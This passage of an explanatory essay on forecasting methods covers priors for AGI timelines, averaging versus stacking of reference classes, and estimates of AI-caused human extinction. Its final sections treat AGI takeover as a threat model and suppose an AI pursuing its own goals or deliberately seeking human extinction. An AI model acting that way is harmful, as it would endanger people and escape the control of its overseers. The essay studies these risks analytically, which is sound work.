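If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with 0.1, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and mostly uses one virtual success. For a first-trial probability of 1/N, the prior is then Beta(1, N − 1), and the cumulative chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives a 50% chance of success within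 about 300 years.

### Davidson's four reference classes

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
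| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, taking a median of 75 years. The conservative estimate corresponds to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, and the optimistic one to a 50% chance within 50 years.

The class of technologies under development in 2020 provides a check on the method. Davidson counts ten potentially transformative ones and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within a decade. If all ten efforts were as old as AI research and had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100, we would expect about 0.6 successes in the 2020s, which is slightly too many. A much higher first-trial probability would predict far too many.

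The ceiling of 1/130 comes from assuming that there have been two transformative developments in history, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. It is a ceiling because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind.

The conjectures have the best data but the weakest connection to AGI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely, which implies that mathematicians resolve about one in 170 open conjectures each year.

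Davidson "did not find it useful to use a precise formula" to combine the four classes. He instead used his judgement to choose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. With 1956 as the starting year, this range implies a 1.5% to 8.9% chance that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036, and the central estimate implies a 4.2% chance.

The table doesn't provide enough information to use a formula, because two of the classes give only an upper bound. "Below 1/130" is consistent with both 1/200 and 1/20,000, so no one can compute its log score without first choosing a number or a distribution.

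### A prior over the rules

Davidson does the formal averaging one step later, over update rules. An update rule, which we call a class model, consists of a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes, a starting date and a definition of a trial. Davidson defines a trial as a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Researcher-years and computing power were both growing fast, so these definitions give more trials before 2036 than calendar years do. The central estimates are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

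Davidson places initial weights on several rules, then updates them on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. Davidson calls these initial weights a hyperprior.

| Estimate | First-trial probability per year | Weight on calendar years | Weight on researcher-years | Weight on computing power | Weight on AGI being impossible | Weight on counting from 2000, not 1956 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
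|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1000 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 1/300 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 20% |
| High | 1/100 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 80% | 18% | 35% |

Davidson chose the initial weights by intuition and says so. The updating is ordinary BMA, with the absence of AGI as the only data.

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights might be optional, but then found that not updating them leads to contradictions. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that it makes a sound on half of presses, at random. If Alex never updates these weights, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses is 58%. But that chance can't exceed 50%, because Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. Updating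 the weights after each silent press reduces it to 44%.

### What 70 years without AGI do to the weights

With one virtual success, we can find the probability that a rule gave to the whole record in three steps:

1. In year j, after j − 1 failures, the chance of success is 1/(N + j − 1), so the chance of another failure is (N + j − 2)/(N + j − 1).
2. The chance of failing in all of the first n years is the product (N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + n − 2)/(N + n − 1).
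3. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

Davidson's simplest example puts equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The probability of that record was 99/163, or 61%, under 1/100 and 999/1063, or 94%, under 1/1000. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 39% and 61%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.2% with the original weights and 4.4% with the updated ones.

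We can extend the example to the end of 2026 by assuming that AGI, as Davidson defines it, still hasn't arrived.

| | 1/100 rule | 1/1000 rule | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in 1956 | 50% | 50% | |
| Weight at the end of 2020 | 39.3% | 60.7% | |
| Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 | 8.9% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Weight at the end of 2026 | 38.5% | 61.5% | |
| Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 | 5.6% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

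Six more years of failure move the weights by less than one percentage point. The forecast falls from 4.4% to 2.7% almost entirely because 10 years remain instead of 16.

The weights move so little because failure was likely under both rules. After 64 years, the 1/1000 rule leads by only 0.44 points of log score, about the lead a 94% forecast would have over a 61% forecast on a single yes-or-no question that resolves yes. The 64 annual trials aren't independent tests of the two classes, since a single obstacle could explain every failure.

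Each rule's estimate also falls with each year of failure. By the end of 2026, the 1/100 rule's estimate for the next year has fallen to 1/170, so its forecasts are closer to those of the 1/1000 rule. If the annual rates had stayed fixed at 1% and 0.1%, 243 years of failure would cut the weight on the higher rate to 10%. With one virtual success, the same change takes about 7,300 years, and the odds against the 1/100 rule never exceed about 10 to 1, however long the failures continue.

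One success would be much more informative. If AGI arrived in 2027, the weight on the 1/100 rule would rise from 39% to 80%, but that update would come too late to help forecast AGI.

The failure to develop AGI so far sharply reduces the weight on rules that implied quick success. When Davidson gives equal weights to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 rules, the weight on the 1/10 rule drops from 33% to 7%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. If one of the options is that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic rule can even produce a lower forecast. With 20% on impossibility and 80% on a 1/100 rule, the weight on impossibility rises to 29% by 2020, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With a 1/10 rule instead, the weight on impossibility rises to 67% and the probability of AGI is 5.9%, because the lack of success so far counts more heavily against the 1/10 rule.

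Davidson finds the same pattern across definitions of a trial. Each test starts with half the weight on a calendar-year rule at 1/300 and half on a rival. The weight on an aggressive computing-power rule, counted from 1956, falls to 23%. The weight on a rule whose trials start only when computing power reaches a much higher level rises to 55%, because that rule implied no chance of AGI by 2020.

### Stacking on past technological goals

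Stacking needs cases in which the classes' forecasts can fail in different ways. For AI timelines, one could use a table of past technological goals that lists when serious work on each began and when it succeeded. The table would also include goals that nobody has reached yet. One would then use each class to forecast how long each goal should have taken, given what people knew at the start.

The unfinished goals need a different score. If a goal succeeded in year t, a class earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to success in exactly that year. If the goal is still unfinished after t years, the class earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to a wait longer than t. For a class with one virtual success, these probabilities are

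success in year t: (N − 1) / ((N − 2 + t)(N − 1 + t))

no success in t years: (N − 1) / (N − 1 + t)

Davidson counts only years in which research took place, so an abandoned goal should stop accumulating failures when people stop working on it. The score for an unfinished goal is fair only if the date its record ends is unrelated to how close the goal is to success. This assumption fails when researchers quit because the goal looks hopeless.

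An invented table of 20 goals shows how much the choice between BMA and stacking can matter. Ten goals were achieved in year 20, and ten remain unachieved after 150 years. One reference class has a first-trial probability of 1/20, and the other has 1/1000.

| | 1/20 class | 1/1000 class |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success in year 20 | 1.28% | 0.10% |
| Probability of no success in 150 years | 11.2% | 86.9% |
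| Total log score on the 20 goals | −65.4 | −70.9 |
| BMA weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Stacking weight | 53% | 47% |

The 1/20 class describes the easy goals well and the 1/1000 class describes the hard ones. The stacked mixture uses both and has a total log score of −56.9, far better than either class alone.

Suppose a new goal has gone unmet for 70 years. The stacking weights apply to whole distributions of waiting times, so ruling out the first 70 years changes them by the same arithmetic that updates Davidson's hyperprior. The weight on the 1/20 class falls from 53% to 21%, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 2.8%. If we start from the BMA weights instead, that chance is 9.9%.

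Stacking could therefore supply the initial weights that Davidson set by intuition. It would also avoid Alex's contradiction, because the mixture is one probability distribution over the whole wait and its weights change as the wait goes on.

### The missing failures

The table's reliability depends on how well it records failures. Davidson's 11 examples all succeeded, and he acknowledges this selection bias and tries to allow for it in his conservative estimate of 1/300.

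To see how large the bias could be, suppose all 11 successes took exactly 75 years. The best-fitting first-trial probability is then about 1/75. If the list also had 11 goals still unfinished after 75 years, the best fit would be about 1/150, and with 33 unfinished goals it would be about 1/300. So Davidson's conservative estimate would be right if the list omits three failures for every success, but nobody has counted the omitted failures.

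The weights are just as sensitive. On the 11 successes alone, BMA favours a 1/50 rule over a 1/300 rule by 86 to 1. Adding only seven goals that are unfinished after 75 years puts the 1/300 rule ahead.

AI Impacts handled unfinished cases better by including conjectures that were still open. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which looks at the conjectures still open at each age and finds the share that mathematicians resolved at that age. Multiplying the shares that stayed open at each age up to a given point gives the chance that a conjecture remains open beyond it. An open conjecture counts at every age it has reached, so nobody has to guess when it will be resolved. AI Impacts still warns that biases probably distort the result. For instance, a conjecture that someone proves within a month may never become famous enough for Wikipedia.

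A list written before the outcomes were known would avoid much of this problem. Davidson suggests collecting the things that people in 1920 thought would be a big deal in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have given calibrated forecasts. Another suggestion is to gather technologies predicted between 1850 and 1920 that seemed crazy at the time. Such a list would include failures, such as airships and food pills, as well as successes.

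Start dates would remain a matter of judgement. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested using the time from a technology's inception to its realisation, which for flight could mean counting from the ancient Greeks. For AGI, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 2000 gives a 12% chance by 2036, while counting from 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 3.3%. Davidson reduces this gap by giving less weight to years with little technological progress. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined. According to a reply there, the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it. That seems right about the arithmetic, but it makes a vague starting point a bigger problem for anyone who wants to score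 those classes.

The four classes would also need some tidying first. If we use the ceiling of 1/130 as a forecast, the class of transformative technologies gives a 44% chance of success within 100 years, and the class of conjectures gives 37%. These forecasts are so close that even a long table of goals would barely determine how to split the weight between the two classes.

One dataset can support two different models of a reference class. AI Impacts' curve has a constant rate, so a conjecture that has stood for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Davidson's version lowers the rate after each failure. The constant rate implies that 83% of conjectures are resolved within 300 years, compared with 64% under Davidson's rule. A forecaster could include both models and use their scores to choose between them.

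### The conjecture class in 2026

The reference class with the best data has since failed the most dramatically. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

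At a rate of 1/170 a year, we would expect about 18 of 100 open problems to be solved in 34 years, which is consistent with the record before 2026. We would expect 0.3 to be solved in six months. The new rate is more than a hundred times the old one.

Treating these 32 solutions as independent when scoring the classes would be a mistake, because they share one cause, better AI, that neither class accounts for. It would put a class with an annual rate of 1/50 almost 39 points ahead of one at 1/170, enough for BMA to give it all the weight. Yet even at a rate of 1/50, the expected number of solutions in those six months was only one.

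Other counts show how much the success rate depends on which problems are included. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 problems. The model fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27%. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions were about 6% of the total. Estimating a success rate from the published results alone would repeat the mistake of studying only technologies that worked.

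Dates of resolution can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a website between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. A table of waiting times should use the date of the proof, not the date of the website update.

The new rate can't simply replace 1/170 in Davidson's table. If 32% of open problems are solved every six months, the annual rate is about 54%, and using that as the first-trial probability for AGI would bring back something very close to Laplace's rule. The old rate is still a reasonable summary of how long hard problems resisted human mathematicians, which is how Davidson used it. The wave of 2026 is evidence about the abilities of AI systems, which the person in isolation since 1956 isn't allowed to know about.

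It also weakens the case for calendar years as trials. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. When a few hours of computing can produce results that decades of human attention did not, how long a problem has been open is a poor measure of the effort put into it. A rule that defines trials by computing power at least allows for a sudden increase in effort, though it would still have needed the right first-trial probability.

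### Class forecasts and current forecasts

Current forecasts are far higher than any mixture of Davidson's calendar-year classes would give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens this century, expected it in 2047. The median expert said 2050.

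For comparison, suppose again that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. The mixture of the 1/100 and 1/1000 rules then gives it a 16% chance of arriving by 2100. Even the 1/50 rule, the most optimistic estimate from any of the four classes, gives only 38%, so no weighting of these classes would reach 80%. The milestones differ, since Davidson's AGI has to match any human at virtually any cognitive task, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

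Most of the gap probably comes from evidence that Davidson chose to leave out. In 2021 this omission made the near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were plainly far from AGI. Davidson suggested correcting for it by assuming no AGI before the end of 2025, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In 2026, the evidence about what AI systems can do makes forecasts from the same classes look too low. Davidson offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust, and after the events of 2026 the adjustment matters much more than the weights on the classes.

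Individual forecasters do respond to such evidence, sometimes by reversing themselves. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks named forecasters and finds that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. Davidson's class weights could not have reflected either change.

### Weights in other timeline models

Other forecasters have also combined several models of AI progress using weights set largely by judgement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using six "anchors". Three anchors assumed neural networks that needed short, medium or long training tasks, and Cotra gave them 20%, 30% and 15% of the weight. Cotra gave 5% to the computation in a human lifetime, and 10% each to the information in the genome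 and the computation done by evolution. The last 10% was for the possibility that all six were too low.

These weights look like BMA's, since each anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation is enough. Scoring them raises Davidson's problem again, because the only outcome so far is that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Davidson tested two rules built on similar hypotheses, pairing each separately with the calendar-year rule at 1/300 and giving both rules in a pair half the starting weight. By 2020, the weight on the human-lifetime rule had fallen to 38%, and the weight on the evolution rule had risen to 55%. The evolution rule gained weight because it put the relevant amount of computation far in the future, and so gave AGI little chance of arriving by 2020.

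More recent models make predictions that we can check sooner. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast of April 2025 used two models. One extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the other added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. The forecasters then used their judgement to account for factors that both models left out, and gave overall dates.

The AI Futures Model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model's original version used time horizons measured by the evaluator METR to estimate how much effective computing power an automated coder would require. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the model's developers have moved their forecasts slightly earlier and feel somewhat more confident because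 their modelling and evidence have improved.

A forecaster can compute a log score within months for a model that predicts time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. If each timeline model gave a full distribution for questions like this, a forecaster could use the actual outcomes to set the models' stacking weights.

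Estimating the weights well would take many such questions, on more than one trend. A model could also forecast next year's time horizon accurately and still be wrong about how long a horizon AGI requires. With only a handful of answers so far, it is hard to improve on equal weights or openly stated judgement.

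## Weighting reference classes for AI catastrophe

Forecasters have to weight reference classes for an AI catastrophe mostly by judgement, because human extinction has never happened from any cause and so there are no past cases to test the classes on. Forecasters of AI timelines can at least test their classes on other technologies that eventually arrived.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) collected six reference classes for what superhuman AGI might do to humanity. Five of them yield a probability that such an AGI causes human extinction by 2070.

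| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out after humans, apes or invasive mammals arrived | 6.69% | 0.524% | 53% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 3.94% | 2.78% | 3% |
| Product defects | Cars, drugs and meat with serious or fatal defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | 3% |
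| Current AI systems | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 3% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, pandemics, nuclear war and others | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 38% |
| All five | | 3.75% | 0.032% | 100% |

The document explains the weights only in words. The last column is an estimate from the document's published averages, and the three small weights are especially rough.

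### How the classes produce their numbers

Freitas-Groff takes the species class most seriously because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence and so should also apply to animals. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Dividing that half by eight gives about 6%, and dividing it by the 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends on which animals count as newly dominant, which is itself a reference class problem.

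The class of inventions contains no extinctions, so its estimates come from smoothing a count of zero. Nine kinds of threatening invention without an extinction give an extinction probability of 5% with the Jeffreys prior, and would give 9% with a flat prior.

For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff fitted several distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and used them to estimate the chance of 8 billion deaths. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers the result uninformative. Its geometric mean is higher than its arithmetic mean only because Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros before calculating the geometric mean. Product defects are hardly more informative, since their rates range from the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years to a chance of about 1 in 5 billion of dying from recalled meat.

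States and firms, the sixth class, are groups of people that are in some sense smarter than any individual. Freitas-Groff looked for parallels to extinction in their history, such as the disappearance of minority languages and self-employment, but decided that these were mostly absorption. The class therefore contributes only to a second forecast, the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control. Estimates of that share run from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that they were so much higher than the estimates for extinction.

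Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely duplicated each other, and made exceptions where the intuitive case for a class seemed strong enough. A reader later suggested adding the other human species that died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Freitas-Groff thought that perhaps one of about 18 fitted this description and considered that too uncertain for a separate class, but had put more weight on the species class because of it.

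The main result is a chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% or 4%. The first figure is the geometric mean and the second is the arithmetic mean. They differ by a factor of more than 100, even though they use the same estimates and weights.

### The averaging rule can matter more than the data

We can see why from the two classes with the most weight, species (6.69%) and known threats (0.00539%). If they get equal weights, their arithmetic mean is 3.3%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.19%, about 18 times lower. To bring the arithmetic mean down to 0.19% by changing the data, we would have to cut the species estimate to about 0.37%.

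Changing the lower estimate has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean. The 0.00539% figure accounts for how rarely most threats, such as large asteroids, occur. If building AGI is more like the asteroid arriving, the better figure is the chance of extinction once a threat has occurred, which Freitas-Groff puts at 0.12%. Using this figure raises the known-threats estimate 23-fold, the arithmetic mean from 3.3% to 3.4%, and the geometric mean from 0.19% to 0.90%.

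| Weight on the species class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

A mixture's forecast is almost exactly 6.69% times the weight on the species class, so that weight nearly determines the forecast. The species class contributes about 95% of Freitas-Groff's overall arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is even more sensitive to the weight in relative terms, doubling with every ten percentage points added to the species class's weight.

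#### The case for the arithmetic mean

If the classes are rival hypotheses and the weights are their probabilities, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. A 50% chance that the risk is 6.69% and a 50% chance that it is nearly zero give an overall risk of 3.3%. Reference classes are rarely true or false in this way, but the arithmetic mean has other advantages that don't depend on that assumption.

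One advantage of the arithmetic mean is that its forecasts add up across time periods. Suppose one reference class gives extinction a 1% chance before 2050 and a 4% chance between 2050 and 2070, and another gives 4% and 1%. Both imply 5% by 2070. The arithmetic mean is 2.5% for each period, which adds up to 5%. The geometric mean is 2% for each period, which adds up to only 4%, even though averaging the two 5% totals geometrically gives 5%. The geometric forecast therefore depends on how we divide up the future before averaging.

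The arithmetic mean also limits losses, as BMA does. With half the weight on the species class, it can never score more than ln 2, or 0.69 points, below that class. If the catastrophe happened, the species class would score −2.7, the arithmetic mean −3.4 and the geometric mean −6.3. If it didn't happen, the geometric mean would score 0.03 points better than the arithmetic mean. With these forecasts, the arithmetic mean has the better expected score of the two means if the true risk is above about 1.1%.

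#### The case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean suits several noisy estimates of one quantity when the errors multiply. If careful people estimate the same risk as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, the middle figure and a natural summary. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 270 and depends mostly on the highest estimate. Freitas-Groff takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than of the probabilities, following a 2021 post by Jaime Sevilla that recommends this for pooling forecasts. For small risks, the two methods give almost the same result.

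Averaging the odds geometrically also gives the same answer whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging. Say we learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This multiplies every class's odds, and therefore their geometric mean, by ten. Averaging the probabilities arithmetically with fixed weights gives 26% if we update after averaging, but 21% if we update before. The mismatch disappears if we also update the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the species class's weight from 50% to 62%. This is therefore more an argument against fixed weights than against mixtures.

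#### Which rule fits reference classes

The disagreement between the species and known-threats classes reflects a substantive question and doesn't look like measurement noise. The question is whether AGI would pursue its own goals, as a species does, or would be a hazard like an asteroid. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates gives a number that neither view supports. The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for combining classes that differ in this way.

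Arithmetic averaging also seems right within a class, because a base rate is an arithmetic mean. One of the 16 yearly estimates in the class of known threats gives the collapse of the vacuum of space a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. If we weight all 16 equally, their arithmetic mean is about 1 in a million and their geometric mean is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Removing the vacuum estimate raises the geometric mean to 5 in 100 million. Adding one extremely unlikely threat to a list shouldn't make the others look safe. Freitas-Groff prevented this by replacing the most extreme values before taking geometric means, but the result then depends on the replacement values.

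### What survival says about the weights

BMA and stacking both use outcomes to weight reference classes, and for human extinction the only outcome so far is survival. Survival always favours the lowest forecast, as did the years without AGI. Stacking would therefore give all the weight to the class with the lowest forecast, known threats. BMA would also shift weight to that class, but slowly.

Suppose that under the species class every past threat had a 6.69% chance of ending humanity, and that we have survived 20 threats. The probability of surviving all 20 was then 0.9331²⁰, or 25%, compared with 99.9% under the class of known threats. Our survival therefore cuts the weight of the species class relative to the known-threats class to about a quarter of what it was. If the two classes started with weights of 50% each, the species class would now have 20%, and the mixture's forecast would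 fall from 3.3% to 1.3%.

The size of this update depends on what counts as a threatening invention and whether several versions of one invention count separately. Freitas-Groff's estimates imply counts from about 7 to about 81. Surviving 7 would divide the odds on the species class by 1.6, and surviving 81 would divide them by about 270. Using the larger count means treating each invention as a separate test, but one reason, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, could explain why none of them caused extinction.

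Someone who favours the species class could also deny that these threats test it. Nuclear weapons and dangerous chemicals don't compete with people for land, so a theory about smarter competitors gives no forecast for them. On that view, the 20 survivals don't change the species class's weight.

#### Nobody could have observed an extinction

A forecaster can only do this calculation in a world where humanity survived, so a disaster that would have prevented us from existing can't appear in the historical record, even if it was likely. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, call this gap an "anthropic shadow".

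One response is to calculate the probability of survival given that somebody is here to notice it. That probability is 1 under every class, so survival doesn't favor any class, and the species class keeps its 50% weight. Others treat survival as ordinary evidence, because survival was less likely if the risk was high, and they would cut the weight to 20%. Philosophers haven't settled which is right. In our example, this choice changes the forecast by a factor of 2.5, much less than the choice of averaging rule does.

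Freitas-Groff points out that selection mainly hides natural risks, which have had hundreds of thousands of years to act, and should have less effect on the record of nuclear weapons or synthetic biology. Beard and colleagues report Gordon Woo's suggestion to study near misses and ask how they could have turned out, which would help with both kinds of threat. Like near misses, disasters that kill only some people are useful because they leave witnesses.

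### Scoring classes on smaller disasters

Steinhardt used lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to count the disasters that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. For disasters that kill at least 10%, Steinhardt puts the rate at about a tenth of that, or 0.2% a year.

If that pattern continued up to 100%, the rate of extinction from any cause would be 0.02% a year, or about 1% in 50 years. The table shows the results if the rate falls faster as disasters get larger.

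| Rate in proportion to | Kills at least 1%, per year | Kills at least 10%, per year | Kills everyone, per year | Extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/share killed | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1/share killed^1.5 | 2% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 1/share killed² | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

The top two rows differ tenfold on the probability of extinction, but the historical record can barely distinguish them. Of 11 disasters that killed at least 1%, we would expect 1.1 to have killed at least 10% under the top row and 0.35 under the middle row. Whether the true count is zero or one, it favours one row over the other by little more than a factor of two.

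Suppose two reference classes have the patterns in the top and bottom rows, and we score them on whether each year brings a disaster that kills at least 1%. Their forecasts are identical every year, so their scores are too, however long we continue. BMA keeps their starting weights, and stacking gives no basis for preferring either, even though one gives extinction a probability 100 times higher than the other.

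To use smaller disasters anyway, a forecaster has to assume several things:

- The pattern across sizes continues to extinction. It already fails at the other end, where disasters that kill 0.1% should have a rate of 20% a year but have one of 8%. Killing the last survivors may also be much harder than killing the first 90% of people.
- The processes that cause large disasters are the ones that cause small ones. Every disaster in Steinhardt's count that killed at least 1% was a war, a famine or an epidemic. An AI system that deliberately pursued human extinction would be a different kind of process.
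- The rates are stable. Steinhardt finds many more disasters in 1850–1950, perhaps because of better records, and fewer since about 1950.
- Some known share of the total belongs to AI. The count covers all causes and contains no disasters that AI caused.

Steinhardt starts from the historical base rate and adjusts it for AI. No technology has yet caused a disaster on this scale by itself, which is a reason for a low estimate. But AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, and Steinhardt finds these properties among the historical causes of catastrophe. The base rate implies about a 5% chance that a disaster will kill 10% of people in the next 25 years. Steinhardt's personal estimate was that AI would add another 10 percentage points, so two-thirds of the total comes from judgement about AI.

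Even specialists who agree on a model can get very different answers from sparse data. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

We can run smaller tests within the species class, because we can observe the extinction of other animals. According to Freitas-Groff, humans apparently drove 62–80% of megafauna extinct in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. For each continent and island, we could score a model with a single extinction rate against one with a higher rate for sudden arrivals. This would improve forecasts within the species class, but it couldn't show how much weight the class deserves for AGI.

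### The objection that no class is informative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of reference classes for AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a reference class is useful to the extent that the process behind its cases resembles the process behind the target. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses and nearly as close for car accidents, where a different dataset might change an insurer's estimate by only 20%. It is much weaker for political events and weaker still for extinction from AI. They say that past extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

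They contrast this with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an impact's energy to how often such impacts occur and how much damage they do. That justifies extrapolating from small impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory for AI, and the table of disaster rates above also lacked one.

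#### Can scores detect an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record doesn't help, because scores can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F gets the better log score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

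In this calculation, F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which events happened. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, and the luck mostly cancels out. F then needs only about 140,000 questions for a 95% chance of a better log score than G, and only about 1,400 of those have a true probability below 1%. Scoring all reference classes on identical cases reduces the effect of luck in the same way.

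So scores can detect exaggerated risks much more easily than the thought experiment suggests, if enough rare events resemble the target. But for AI extinction nobody has 1,400 comparable questions, or even ten, and that part of the objection holds for learned weights as much as for forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks on incentives also matter for the choice of averaging rule. A forecaster who thinks a risk could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 gets the best expected log score by reporting the arithmetic mean of those beliefs, which is close to the top of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". If so, a forecaster could publish 1% while believing that the risk is probably far lower.

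#### Replies

Freitas-Groff had already answered a related complaint, that people on each side will keep proposing classes that suit them. The reply is that some classes are more plausible than others, and that collecting them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. For extinction, only the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived gives a probability well above 50%. Someone who thinks extinction is likely therefore needs either that analogy or an argument that doesn't rest on base rates. Knowing this is useful even if we don't trust any of the averages.

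A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that unreliable probabilities could be wrong in either direction, so they can't support the essay's confidence that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. The reader suggests choosing policies that would also be beneficial if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in the essay by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, but deciding who has to justify a policy doesn't make the risk lower.

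Both sides could accept that no record of outcomes supports a precise weight on the species class, but they disagree about what to do in that case. A government that rejects all such numbers still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any amount it chooses implies that the risk is larger than some values and smaller than others.

### What forecasters say

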